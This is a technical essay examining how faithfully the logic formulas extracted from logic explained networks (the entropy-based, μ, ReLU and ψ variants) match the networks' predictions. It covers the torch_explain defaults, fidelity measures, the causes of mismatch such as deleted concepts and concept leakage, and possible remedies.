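The published library, torch_explain, has several settings that the eight steps don't mention. PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs* documents two extraction functions, one for a single class and one for all classes, with different defaults:

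| Setting | `explain_class` | `explain_classes` |
|---|---|---|
| Most concepts in one minterm | no limit | 1,000 |
| Most minterms to combine | 3 | 1,000 |
| Try every combination of the top minterms | yes | no |
| Shorten individual minterms | no | no |

A limit of three minterms can make a formula much worse, while a limit of 1,000 has no effect in practice. If the table for even digits kept all ten concepts, the class would need five minterms, so a formula with only three would miss two of the five even digits, or roughly 40% of the even images. One function could therefore return a poor formula and the other a perfect one for the same trained network.

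Searching every combination of minterms means trying only seven combinations for three minterms but about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000, which is presumably why `explain_classes` leaves the search off. When the minterms are complete, the search gains little over judging each one separately. It becomes more useful if the user chooses to shorten individual minterms, since shortened terms can overlap.

That shortening also seems to differ from Quine-McCluskey. The library has a further option, off by default, that allows a simplification only if the simplified formula is 100% accurate. This suggests that the library can drop a concept from a term even when doing so introduces errors, whereas Quine-McCluskey never changes a formula's output. A short formula from the library may therefore not match its truth table exactly.

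The default threshold for the network's output is 0. If a sigmoid later turns the output into a probability, as in the XOR tutorial's training, this is equivalent to a probability threshold of 0.5, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The two thresholds aren't equivalent if a softmax turns the outputs for all the classes into probabilities. The predicted species is then the one with the highest output, and several species, or none, could have an output above 0 for the same bird.

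The choice of labels probably matters more. PyTorch Explain's *Get logic explanations from the neural model* lists target labels among the inputs for both extracting and validating formulas, and the XOR tutorial passes the true labels. Validation against true labels favours formulas that classify the samples correctly, rather than directly favouring those that match the network. If the network makes a systematic mistake, a minterm that describes it will lower the score and may be left out. A user who mainly wants to know how the network behaves could pass the network's predictions instead.

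### IF, Only IF and IFF rules

The extraction yields only the formula φ. The training loss determines which way the arrow between φ and the class should point, as with the ψ network. Ciravegna and colleagues distinguish three types of rule. In the table, y is 1 for samples in the class and 0 for all others, and f is the network's output, which lies between 0 and 1.

| Name | Rule | Loss for one sample |
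|---|---|---|
| IF | class → φ | max(0, y − f) |
| Only IF | φ → class | max(0, f − y) |
| IFF | class ↔ φ | −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f) |

The first two names are easy to misread, so it is safer to go by the arrow. An IF rule means "if it is a bobolink, then it has a black belly", which makes the black belly necessary. In ordinary usage, "it is a bobolink if it has a black belly" makes the black belly sufficient. In this terminology, bicycle → saddle ∨ handlebar is an IF rule, and (nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human is an Only IF rule.

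Suppose that the network gives a bobolink an output of 0.7 and some other bird an output of 0.2. The IF loss is 0.3 for the bobolink and zero for the other bird. It never penalizes a false alarm, so it favours a broad formula that covers every bobolink. The Only IF loss is zero for the bobolink and 0.2 for the other bird. It never penalizes a miss, so it favours a narrow formula. The IFF loss is the ordinary cross-entropy and penalizes both birds, by 0.36 and 0.22. (Ciravegna and colleagues print it without the minus signs, which would reward errors if anyone minimized it as written.)

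A doctor could use an IF rule to rule out a diagnosis, since a patient who doesn't satisfy φ can't have it, and an Only IF rule to confirm one. But each one-way loss has a trivial solution. A network that always outputs 1 has an IF loss of zero, and its formula is true of everything. A network that always outputs 0 has an Only IF loss of zero, and it has no positive rows to extract a formula from. To prevent this, Ciravegna and colleagues suggest fixing or removing the network's offsets, so that the output has to depend on the concepts.

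All the supervised experiments use the IFF loss, and the entropy-based network also trains with cross-entropy. The double arrow reflects this training objective, but the extraction does not check that it holds. If step 7 leaves out a rare minterm, some samples that the network puts in the class no longer satisfy φ, so the implication from class to φ fails for them. The `material` option in `explain_classes` scores a formula as a one-way implication, which is more lenient because it ignores errors in the other direction.

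### What the quantifier adds

With its quantifier written out, the bobolink rule is

∀x: Bobolink(x) ↔ BlackBelly(x) ∧ ¬GreyUpperTail(x) ∧ ¬BlackUpperTail(x)

Every predicate applies to the same x, so whether an image satisfies the rule depends only on four truth values, one for the class and three for the concepts. For each of the eight combinations of concept values, the rule allows one class value and excludes the other, so it excludes eight of the sixteen possible combinations of all four values. A propositional formula, which has no variables or quantifiers, can exclude the same eight.

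Quine-McCluskey is an algorithm for propositional formulas, but it can work on these rules because two rules of this kind are equivalent exactly when their propositional versions are. One can therefore drop the quantifier, simplify the formula and put the quantifier back.

A rule such as "every chick in the photograph is next to an adult of the same species" needs two variables, a relation between them and a second quantifier. A LEN can't discover such a rule from one-place concepts. Somebody could add "chick next to an adult of its species" as a single concept, but the annotator would then do the relational reasoning, and the formula would contain only the result.

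The quantifier "for every x" extends the rule from the samples run through the network, which are all the truth table covers, to all possible inputs. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge this step and assume that the rules generalize to combinations of concepts outside the data.

### Repeated and missing rows

An empirical truth table has one row per sample, rather than one per combination of inputs like a textbook truth table. Common combinations therefore repeat, as in samples A and C of the XOR example. The repeats don't lengthen the formula, because identical minterms count as one. Ciravegna and colleagues report that many samples share the same minterm in practice. The repeats also provide the counts used in step 6. Two samples with the same true/false values can still get different outputs from the network, which is one source of errors in the formula.

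Missing rows are harder to deal with. With m concepts there are 2ᵐ possible combinations, and many may never occur in the data. Fourteen concepts give 16,384 combinations, more than the 11,788 photographs in CUB. The data may well contain every combination if there are only three concepts, since there are just eight. A short list of concepts therefore makes the table more complete and the formula easier to read.

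The formula is an OR of minterms that occurred, so it is false for any combination of the remaining concepts that never occurred, whatever the network would have output. If a sample is new only in concepts that step 3 deleted, the formula gives it the same truth value as the samples that share its remaining values.

The two rules for even digits differ because the μ network dropped the even digits from its table and the ReLU network kept them. Each image has exactly one digit, so only ten of the 1,024 combinations of digit concepts occur in the labels. Both rules are right on those ten, but they disagree on 27 others. For example, the image network might score every digit below 0.5 when given a smudge, a case the labels don't cover. The smudge is then even under the μ network's rule, because no odd digit is present, but not under the ReLU network's rule, because no even digit is present.

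Electronic circuit designers have long treated missing rows another way. They mark the rows as "don't care" and let the simplification make them true or false, whichever gives the shorter formula. *Logic*, part of the documentation for the Python symbolic mathematics library SymPy, describes a function that turns truth tables into formulas and accepts an optional list of "don't care" rows.

This would help in the XOR example with x₃ left in the table, because Quine-McCluskey could then drop the spurious ¬x₃. But it could equally well arrive at

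(¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃)

This formula fits all five samples and is as short as the correct one, but it isn't XOR. Don't-care rows allow shorter formulas because unobserved cases can be given whichever output shortens the formula, but that output may differ from the network's.

Running the missing combinations through the network would avoid most of the guessing. Five concepts give only 32 rows, and the table records the network's outputs rather than true labels, so nobody has to annotate anything. The ψ network's tables already list every combination of a neuron's few inputs. In an entropy-based network, the deleted concepts are still inputs, so someone would have to choose realistic values for them, and the output could depend on that choice. Some combinations are also impossible, such as a patient whose age is both high and low. Marking these as "don't care" would be harmless, but someone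 who knows what the concepts mean would have to identify them.

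## How closely do the formulas match the network's predictions?

Fidelity is how well a formula's verdicts match the network's predictions. Explanation accuracy is how well they match the true labels.

A formula can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a network has learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. The table compares two possible formulas for its wolf class, "snow" and "grey fur", on six invented photographs:

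| Photograph | Wolf? | Network's answer | "snow" | "grey fur" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey wolf in snow | yes | yes | true | true |
| grey wolf on grass | yes | no | false | true |
| grey wolf in a forest | yes | no | false | true |
| brown dog in snow | no | yes | true | false |
| white dog in snow | no | yes | true | false |
| brown dog on grass | no | no | false | false |

"Snow" matches the network on all six photographs but the labels on only two, so it has a fidelity of 100% and is right about a third of the animals. "Grey fur" has the opposite scores. Barbiero and colleagues report explanation accuracy as an F1 score, which ignores the cases that both the formula and the labels put outside the class:

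F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. "Snow" has one hit, two false alarms and two misses, so its F1 score is also 33%.

"Snow" correctly explains this network, even though it is a bad rule for recognizing wolves. A user who saw only "grey fur" would think the network was sound. The library's extraction functions validate formulas against labels, so they can favour a rule like "grey fur" if one fits the labels.

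Explanation accuracy and fidelity can't differ much when the network is nearly always right. On MNIST, the ψ network classified 99.80% of the digits correctly, and Ciravegna and colleagues report 65.64% explanation accuracy and 65.68% fidelity for its formulas. Fidelity is therefore most informative where the network makes many mistakes, as on MIMIC-II.

A formula can also be more accurate than its network. In the XOR example that Ciravegna and colleagues published with their code, the μ network scores 99% on test data and its formula 100%. If both scores come from the same samples, the formula misdescribes the network on the 1% that the network gets wrong. (The printed code sets aside only ten test samples, which can't produce a score of 99%, so the outputs probably come from another version of the example.)

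### The reported scores

The table gives fidelity as a percentage. The figures for the entropy-based network come from Barbiero and colleagues, and the μ and ReLU figures come from Ciravegna and colleagues. The ψ figures appear in both papers.

| Dataset | Entropy-based | μ | ReLU | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.11 | 88.37 | 75.62 | 51.63 |
| V-Dem | 90.90 | 94.73 | 96.36 | 69.67 |
| MNIST parity | 99.63 | 99.83 | 99.85 | 65.68 |
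| CUB | 99.86 | 95.21 | 89.28 | 77.34 |

Decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, which learn an ordered list of if-then rules, score 100% on every dataset because they make their predictions with the rules themselves.

On every dataset, the entropy-based network's formulas match its predictions far more closely than the ψ network's formulas match theirs. The ψ network's formulas for intensive care patients agree with its predictions barely more than half the time, and its fidelity on V-Dem has a standard deviation of more than ten points between runs. A reader can inspect every neuron in the ψ network, but that evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful formula, at least when rounding errors add up from layer to layer.

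The entropy-based network has higher fidelity than the μ network only on CUB. The μ network leads on MIMIC-II by about nine points, more than three times the standard deviation of its own score. It also leads on V-Dem and, by a tiny margin, on MNIST.

The two papers describe their tests differently, so small gaps in the scores shouldn't count for much. Both use cross-validation, which splits the data into equal parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn after training on the rest. Barbiero and colleagues describe five folds and report standard errors. Ciravegna and colleagues describe ten folds (five for CUB, because the rule lists took about three hours per fold) and report standard deviations. Yet the two papers' average scores for the ψ network match to the second decimal on all four datasets. Different runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the ψ scores almost certainly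 come from the same runs, and one of the descriptions is probably inaccurate.

### What counts as a match

Neither paper says how it calculates the agreement between formula and network. With 200 bird species, this makes an enormous difference.

Counting how often each species' formula and the network give the same yes-or-no answer can give a high score to a formula that describes nothing. The network assigns only about one photograph in 200 to any given species, so a formula that is never true agrees with it about 99.5% of the time.

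A test fold of CUB has about 2,358 photographs, or about twelve per species. The table shows what a score of 99.86% would mean under three ways of counting:

| Way of counting | Score if no formula is ever true | Disagreements at 99.86% |
|---|---|---|
| For each species, does the formula give the network's yes or no? | 99.5% | about 3 per species, or 660 in all |
| For each photograph, is the formula for the network's species the only true one? | 0% | about 3 in all |
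| F1 for each species, using the network's predictions as the target | 0% | about 7 in all |

Under the second or third method, the formulas would describe the network almost perfectly. Under the first, the average formula would be wrong about three photographs for every twelve that the network assigned to its species. That is too many errors to call the match almost perfect, though a formula that is never true would do much worse, because it would be wrong about all twelve.

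Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the formula's and network's outputs were independent, each positive at its usual rate. A formula that is never true gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect match gets 1. If the CUB score counts species by species, and the formula and network are each positive for one photograph in 200, pₑ is 0.990 and kappa is about 0.86. For MNIST, where about half the digits are even, a score of 99.63% gives a kappa of about 0.99. CUB, which has the highest reported fidelity, would therefore rank below MNIST on kappa.

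The problem can also arise with two classes if one is much more common. Suppose the network predicted recovery for 80% of the MIMIC-II patients. A formula that predicted recovery for every patient would then agree with it 80% of the time, more than the 79.11% reported for the extracted formulas. If the extracted formulas also predicted recovery for 80% of patients, their kappa would be about 0.35, compared with 0.58 if both they and the network predicted recovery for half.

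On MIMIC-II, the fidelity score also depends on how one counts patients who satisfy both formulas or neither. Suppose there are 20 such patients in 100 and the formulas match the network on the other 80. For each of the 20, one formula matches the network and the other doesn't, so scoring each class separately gives a fidelity of 90%. Counting only the patients for whom both formulas match gives 80%.

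### Clues to the measure

PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanation metrics* documentation lists functions for complexity, consistency and accuracy but none for fidelity. The accuracy function takes a formula, the input data, the labels and one target class, so a user could obtain a fidelity score for that class by passing the network's predictions in place of the labels. The documentation doesn't show whether either research group calculated its published fidelity scores this way. The calculation may be in the Ciravegna and colleagues repository, which has an experiment notebook for each dataset.

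A decision tree and its rule are the same thing, so any single measure must give them the same score. But Ciravegna and colleagues report a model accuracy of 77.53% and an explanation accuracy of 69.15% for trees on MIMIC-II, and 81.62% and 89.36% respectively on CUB. The two accuracies must therefore be different measures.

Explanation accuracy on CUB can't be plain agreement counted species by species. A tree that misclassifies 18.38% of the photographs makes two errors on each of them, one for the species it predicted and one for the correct species. Spread over 200 species, these errors would give an accuracy of about 99.8%, but the reported figure is 89.36%. An F1 score averaged over the answers "in the species" and "not in the species" fits much better. It would be roughly 82% for the first answer and over 99.9% for the second, which averages to about 91%, close to the reported figure.

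The μ network's fidelity of 95.21% on CUB is unlikely to be plain species-by-species agreement. If it were, the average formula would disagree with the network on about 113 photographs in a fold, even though the network assigns only about twelve to each species. Formulas that disagreed so often could hardly reach the reported explanation accuracy of 93.69%, an F1 measure, unless a few species had formulas that were true of nearly every bird and the rest had excellent ones.

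The meaning of the entropy-based network's 99.86% is less clear. The network trails the μ network on all three two-class problems and leads only on CUB, which has 200 classes. One would expect this pattern if its score counted agreement species by species and the μ network's score used a stricter measure. But Barbiero and colleagues print 99.86% in the same table as the ψ network's 77.34%, and a table should use one measure throughout. Until someone establishes how the 99.86% was calculated, the CUB scores are poor evidence that the entropy-based network is more faithful than the μ network.

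### Held-out data from the same source

Barbiero and colleagues label their fidelity table "out-of-distribution", but their text describes unseen samples from five-fold cross-validation. Those samples come from the same collection as the training data, whereas "out-of-distribution" usually means that the test data come from a different source or follow a different pattern.

All the MIMIC-II samples come from the intensive care units of a single hospital. The 79.11% fidelity therefore applies to new patients at that hospital, and fidelity could be lower at another one, where different combinations of conditions might be common. An out-of-distribution test on V-Dem could train the network on records from before 1990 and test it on later ones. If the folds divide the records at random, the network may be trained on a country's 1990 record and tested on its nearly identical 1991 record.

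On MNIST and CUB, even the held-out samples may give the label head few new combinations of concepts, since all photographs of a species share one attribute profile and all handwritten 4s are the same digit. A new combination appears only when the image network makes an unfamiliar mistake. High fidelity on these two datasets therefore mostly shows that the formula reproduces the network's predictions for inputs similar to those it was extracted from.

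This is still worth knowing, since a formula that failed even there would be useless. But a user can't judge from it how far to trust the formula after the data change, which is often when people most want an explanation.

### How close to a white box?

A white-box model, such as a small decision tree, has a decision process that people can read directly. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the entropy-based network comes "very close to a white box model". Ciravegna and colleagues make a similar claim for the μ and ReLU networks, citing fidelity that is often above 90%. In their table, which includes an additional experiment on MIMIC-II, five of the ten scores for these two networks are above 90%.

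The formulas describe the entropy-based network's predictions reasonably well on MNIST, where the two disagree on fewer than four predictions in a thousand. They disagree on about one in eleven on V-Dem and about one in five on MIMIC-II, where a wrong explanation could do the most harm. One in five is too many for a doctor to treat the formula as the reason for a prediction without checking that the formula and the network agree for that patient.

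Someone who reads a white-box model such as a decision tree knows in advance that its rule will give the model's answer for every future patient. A logic explained network doesn't offer this guarantee, even if its formulas match its predictions closely on average. The user has only an estimate from past samples of how often the two agree, and the formula doesn't indicate where they will differ.

Software could partly address this problem by running both the formula and the network for every patient and flagging any disagreement. Both run quickly once the concept scores are available. At 79.11% fidelity, the software would flag about 21 patients in every 100, if the score is the percentage of patients for whom the two agree. The doctor would know not to rely on the formula for those patients, but would then have no explanation for them. For the others, the formula would give the same answer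 as the network, but possibly for different reasons.

One could also discard the network and predict with the formula alone. Fidelity would then be 100% by definition, as it is for a decision tree, and whether to do this would depend on how much accuracy the formula loses.

### When the network imitates another model

When a logic explained network imitates an opaque classifier, the network's errors and the formula's can add up or cancel out. Suppose the network matches the classifier on 90% of cases in a two-class problem, and the formula matches the network on 90%. The formula could then match the classifier on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

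On MIMIC-II, Ciravegna and colleagues trained an opaque classifier, trained logic explained networks to reproduce its predictions, and compared the predictions of the extracted formulas directly with the classifier's. They report fidelity of 55.72% for the ψ network's formulas, 74.14% for the ReLU network's and 88.37% for the μ network's.

The μ network's score looks like a copying error. It is identical to the score from the experiment in which the μ network was the classifier, including the standard deviation of 2.73. The scores for explanation accuracy, complexity and consistency are also identical in the two experiments. The μ network matched the opaque classifier on only 79.44% of cases, so for the score to be right, its formulas would have to match that classifier more often than the network itself does. This is possible, but together with the repeated figures it is a good reason to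 set the score aside. That leaves the ReLU network's score of 74.14%, roughly one mismatch in four, and the ψ network's much lower score.

The 81 to 96% agreement reported for GLGExplainer, which explains graph neural networks, isn't comparable with these scores because it doesn't measure the formulas. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* calls this agreement "fidelity". A separate test compared the formulas with the true labels, and they were right on 98% of test cases in a synthetic dataset, 83% in a dataset of molecules and 84% in a third dataset. These are good results for such short rules, but they don't show how often a formula matches the network's answer, especially when the network is wrong.

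*J-Miner* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, shows why matching verdicts may not be enough. It extracts compact rules from language models fine-tuned as text classifiers. A second model, the reader, estimates from the text which concepts are present, and a fixed rule turns those estimates into a verdict. Like logic explained networks, the rules map named concepts to a class, and the experiments measure fidelity to the original classifier.

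Across six two-class tasks, the predictions matched the original classifier's in 91.1% of cases on average when the reader was trained only to recover the concepts. Training it on the classifier's predictions as well raised fidelity to 93.3% but lowered its F1 score for recovering the concepts from 0.686 to 0.655.

The same rules had a fidelity of only 88.8% when they used the concept states from the original classifier. So the reader's imperfect estimates produced better agreement than the states they were supposed to reproduce. An error in a concept often doesn't change a rule's output, and some errors can correct a mismatch between the rule and the classifier. A fidelity score can't reveal these errors because it compares only the final answers.

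## Why do the formula and the network disagree?

On the intensive care data, the formulas and the network disagree about roughly one patient in five. The method's equations allow four possible causes. The network uses concepts that the formula leaves out. It works with graded scores rather than the formula's true and false values. The extraction chooses minterms by checking them against the true labels, not the network's predictions. The formula is automatically false for any combination of concepts that never appeared in the data.

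### Deleted concepts still affect the output

The entropy layer shrinks weak concepts but leaves them connected, whereas the truth table omits them entirely. A single neuron with two concepts is enough to produce a mismatch. Suppose it recognizes yellow-headed blackbirds with a weight of 1.56 for yellow forehead, a weight of 1.0 for black primary colour and a bias (the offset b) of −1.8. These numbers are invented, but the temperature is τ = 0.7, which Barbiero and colleagues used for both MIMIC-II and CUB. The relevance score of black primary colour is

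α̃₂ = exp(−(1.56 − 1.0)/0.7) = exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45

This is below 0.5, so the colour gets no column in the truth table. It still enters the calculation, though:

z = 1.56c₁ + 0.45c₂ − 1.8

The network puts a bird in the class if z is above zero.

| Yellow forehead | Black primary colour | z | Network | "yellow forehead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | yes | true |
| 1 | 0 | −0.24 | no | true |
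| 0 | 1 | −1.35 | no | false |
| 0 | 0 | −1.80 | no | false |

The network has learned "yellow forehead AND black plumage", but the extraction can return only "yellow forehead" or no formula at all. A yellow warbler has the forehead without the black plumage, so it satisfies the formula but the network rejects it. Choosing different minterms can't fix this, because the extraction no longer has the black plumage column that separates the two birds.

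In a one-neuron network, a deleted concept has less than half the top concept's effect on z, because its weight is no larger and its relevance score is below 0.5. Three deleted concepts can still have a larger combined effect than the top one. Many very weak concepts can also add up. If the top concept has a weight of 3.0, a concept with a relevance score of 0.05 has a weight of about 0.9 and contributes 0.045, but forty of them contribute 1.8. MIMIC-II has 90 concepts, and its published formulas use three each. In deeper networks, later layers can amplify or cancel these contributions.

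### Different scores can share one row

Keeping both columns would fix the disagreement for the warbler but not for every bird. Two photographs with scores of (1, 1) and (0.55, 1) both become (true, true), so they share a row in the truth table. But z is 0.21 for the first and −0.49 for the second, so the network accepts the first and rejects the second.

When the score for black primary colour is 1, the network accepts a bird only if its yellow-forehead score is at least 0.87, whereas the formula counts the forehead as yellow at 0.5. If the colour score drops to 0.6, the forehead score must be at least 0.98. The network adds up evidence, so it can reject a bird with an uncertain forehead score even if the bird has every other feature.

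Barbiero and colleagues write the class-level explanation as

∀ĉ: φ(ĉ) ↔ f̄(ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of true/false values for the concepts that passed the cut-off, φ is the formula and f̄ is the network's output after rounding. That output depends on all the graded scores, including those of the deleted concepts, but in the equation it is a function of ĉ alone. So f̄(ĉ) has no single value when samples with the same ĉ get different outputs.

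This puts a ceiling on fidelity that anyone can calculate before extracting a formula. Suppose row r of the table covers nᵣ samples, and the network puts pᵣ of them in the class. A formula has to give all nᵣ the same verdict, so at best it sides with the majority:

highest possible agreement = Σᵣ max(pᵣ, nᵣ − pᵣ) / N

N is the total number of samples. If 60 samples share a row and the network accepts 45 of them, any formula over those columns will disagree with the network on at least 15. A low ceiling means the problem lies in the deleted concepts or the rounding. If the ceiling is high but the fidelity is low, the extracted formula is worse than those columns allow.

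### The extraction checks minterms against labels

Suppose 100 validation patients share a row. The network predicts non-recovery for 90 of them, but only 40 failed to recover. Adding the row's minterm to the non-recovery formula would make the formula right for 40 of these patients and wrong for 60. This would lower its accuracy, so the procedure leaves the minterm out. The formula then disagrees with the network on 90 of the 100 patients. If the procedure chose minterms to match the network, it would keep this one, and the formula would disagree on ten.

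This happens only in rows where the network's usual output differs from the usual label, which requires the network to make many errors there, at least 50 in the example. In general, judging each minterm by labels can add at most twice the network's error rate to the mismatch on the same data. On MNIST, where the network is wrong on 0.19% of the digits, that limit is about 0.4%. On MIMIC-II, where it is wrong on 21% of the patients, the limit is about 42%, which is too loose to rule anything out.

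The labels also influenced the formulas earlier, when Barbiero and colleagues chose settings such as τ and λ. Their grid search aimed to maximize the accuracy of the network and of its formulas, but did not include fidelity in the objective. It could therefore have rejected a setting that produced a more faithful formula in favor of one whose formula was more accurate but less faithful.

### New combinations have no row

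The entropy-based network's rules for even and odd digits each have five minterms, and every minterm includes all ten digits, so 1,014 of the 1,024 possible combinations satisfy neither rule. If the image network scores both 4 and 9 above 0.5 for a badly written digit, the image is neither even nor odd according to the formulas, but the label head still has to output one of the two labels.

Long rules for birds have the same weakness. The formula for the least flycatcher is a single minterm with ten concepts, such as a notched tail and no black on the throat. One wrong attribute score makes the formula false, but in the network the nine correct scores can outweigh it.

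A user can estimate how often new combinations will turn up with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of combinations seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 30 combinations appeared once each among 1,000 patients, about 3% of new patients from the same source should have a combination missing from the table.

### Formulas for different classes can contradict each other

Barbiero and colleagues printed these two formulas for MIMIC-II:

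recover ↔ ¬liver ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer

non-recover ↔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal IV)

"Liver" stands for liver impairment and "normal IV" for a normal first-day intravenous value. A younger patient with a stroke and no cancer satisfies neither formula, and an old patient whose only other problem is an abnormal first-day value satisfies both. The network predicts one outcome for each patient, so one of the two double arrows must fail for each of these patients. Of the 32 possible combinations of the five concepts, exactly one formula is true in 22, neither is true in nine and both are true in one.

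(One could try to rescue both arrows by applying them to the two outputs separately, since each output has its own threshold and both could pass it. But then the formulas would describe those raw outputs, not the prediction that a doctor sees.)

Every country satisfies at least one of the two V-Dem formulas, and a country can satisfy both. The first classifies a country as an electoral democracy if it has free and fair elections, elected officials and civil society participation. The second classifies it as a non-electoral democracy if it lacks any one of five features: those three, equal access to power, and an equal distribution of resources. A country that fails the first formula lacks at least one of the three electoral features, so it satisfies the second. A country with all three but very unequally distributed resources satisfies both. Someone who read only the first formula would therefore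 conclude that inequality is irrelevant to the classification, even though it is decisive under the second.

Rules for different bird species can overlap too. The rule for the black-billed cuckoo is grey legs and a brown crown, and the rule for the mangrove cuckoo is a buff belly, grey legs and no black back. A bird with grey legs, a brown crown, a buff belly and a brown back satisfies both.

These conflicts arise because each class has its own relevance scores and truth table. Even if the network's two outputs were exact opposites, summarizing them with different concepts could produce formulas that are not opposites. The conflicts are easy to find because the check requires only the formulas and a list of patients.

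### Concept leakage

Rounding hides more when a score carries information that the concept's name doesn't express, which researchers call concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

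In this formula, ĉᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ is its true value, y is the class and H(y) is the entropy of the class. CTL (concepts-task leakage) is above zero if the score predicts the class better than the true value does.

In one experiment, Parisini and colleagues defined the class as c₁ OR c₂ and compared a model that rounded its concept scores with one that passed on graded scores. After rounding at 0.5, both had practically the same concept accuracy. But the second model's unrounded scores for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the class, which concept accuracy does not measure.

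Suppose, to extend the example, that the score for c₁ is 0.05 when both concepts are absent, 0.35 when only c₂ is present and 0.95 when c₁ is present. A network can then recognize the class from this score alone by accepting anything above 0.2. The entropy penalty favours this solution because it relies on a single concept. The extracted formula would be c₁, although the network also accepts every case in which only c₂ is present. The c₁ score here carries information about c₂, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls inter-concept leakage, as opposed to task leakage, where the extra information is about the class.

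In a more extreme case, from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a model predicts whether a digit is even from the concepts "4" and "5", on data that contain no 4s or 5s. Graded scores can help because other digits resemble a 4 or a 5 to different degrees. If all the scores stay below 0.5, every image has the same row, ¬4 ∧ ¬5, and no formula can separate even from odd. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on synthetic data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones.

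*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds the same route in image classifiers. It describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies well isn't relying on what the concepts mean. A model with label-free concepts leaked strongly because its head used class information in the graded scores. A model that represents the dependencies between concepts showed no sign of leakage. Both tests could be run on a logic explained network with few changes.

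For birds, the best evidence comes from Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They fitted simple linear classifiers to the concept scores of a standard bottleneck model, once with graded scores and once with binary ones:

| Concept labels used in training | Species accuracy, graded scores | Species accuracy, binary scores |
|---|---|---|
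| one profile per species | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| separate labels for each photograph | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The entropy-based network used one profile per species, where rounding does almost no harm. This suggests that the gradations hold little extra information about the species on CUB. But Saralajew and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the binary scores. Rounding could change more of the predictions of a label head that has already learned to use graded scores.

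Even with a small gap, the scores may not reflect the attributes they are named after. Each species has a single concept profile, so even a binary list of concepts can identify the species, and an image network can do well by recognizing the bird and filling in its usual attributes. To find where the evidence came from, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that scores each concept from a small patch of the photograph. With species-level labels, the decisive patch was near the correct part for 80% of the head concepts tested but only 18% of the body concepts. For concepts about the body, wings and tail, the model often used a patch on the head.

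So "black belly" in the bobolink's formula could partly mean "has a bobolink's head". Measuring fidelity would not reveal this, since the formula and the label head receive the same misleading score. Leakage causes a mismatch only if rounding removes the leaked information. Otherwise, the formula can match the network and still mislead the reader about what the model used in the image.

### Which causes apply to which dataset

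| Dataset | Deleted concepts | Graded scores | Checking against labels | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | yes | no, inputs are 0 or 1 | yes, network wrong on 21% | unlikely with three concepts |
| V-Dem | yes | yes | some, network wrong on 5% | unlikely with three to five concepts |
| MNIST parity | no, all ten kept | yes | very little | yes |
| CUB | yes | yes | some, network wrong on 7% | yes, for longer rules |

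MIMIC-II has the lowest fidelity. Rounding can't be the cause, because the inputs are already categories. Missing combinations probably aren't the cause either, because a database of this size should contain all eight combinations of three concepts. The likely causes are the deleted concepts and the use of labels. The published experiments don't show how much each contributes, but calculating the ceiling on agreement would.

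On MNIST, the formula's complexity was exactly 50 in every fold, so the layer kept all ten digits each time. Deleted concepts therefore can't explain the few mismatches between the formula and the network.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Choosing minterms by fidelity** is the easiest remedy because it needs no retraining. A user only has to give PyTorch Explain the network's predictions in place of the labels. If the procedure then evaluates each minterm separately, the formula reaches the ceiling on the validation data. However, the formula also copies the network's mistakes, which makes it a worse classifier, and it may become longer because some minterms that the labels would have excluded are now worth keeping. Both drawbacks are acceptable to someone auditing a model.

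**Hard pruning** removes the influence of deleted concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues pruned the μ network halfway through training, then trained it for the remaining rounds so it could adjust. Pruning black primary colour from the blackbird network could make the formula "yellow forehead" an exact description of the network, but the network could no longer tell the blackbird from the warbler. A pruned concept can't come back, even if it turns out to be needed.

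The μ network needs a separate network for each class and produces longer rules, averaging 15.8 terms on MIMIC-II compared with 3.5 for the entropy-based network. Its accuracy was about one percentage point higher on MIMIC-II but lower on V-Dem (90.4% compared with 94.5%). These differences can't be attributed to pruning alone, because the two designs differ in other ways.

Pruning didn't make the μ network's formulas exact either, and they still disagreed with the network on about 12% of MIMIC-II cases. The concepts in its published rules are categories such as "high age", so its inputs may all have been binary. If they were, the network gave every patient in a given row of the truth table the same output, and a formula listing every positive row would have matched it on all the combinations in the table. The remaining mismatch would then come mainly from minterms that the extraction left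 out, which makes the choice of minterms look more important than the papers suggest.

**Binary concepts** solve the rounding problem by rounding before the label head instead of after it. The head then can't use hidden gradations, and Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models of this kind. But a belly scored 0.51 counts as much as one scored 0.99, so the network loses useful information about uncertainty. The linear classifiers lost half a point of species accuracy with species profiles and five points with labels for each photograph, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Rounding also blocks the ordinary training signal from the label head to the image network, so designers usually train the two separately. Separate training can also protect concept accuracy, which fell from 90% to 71% when Saralajew and colleagues trained their patch-based model jointly.

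Combining binary concepts with hard pruning makes the network's output depend only on the truth-table row. A formula can then be exact for every combination in the data. Closer agreement would require a head that computes the rule itself.

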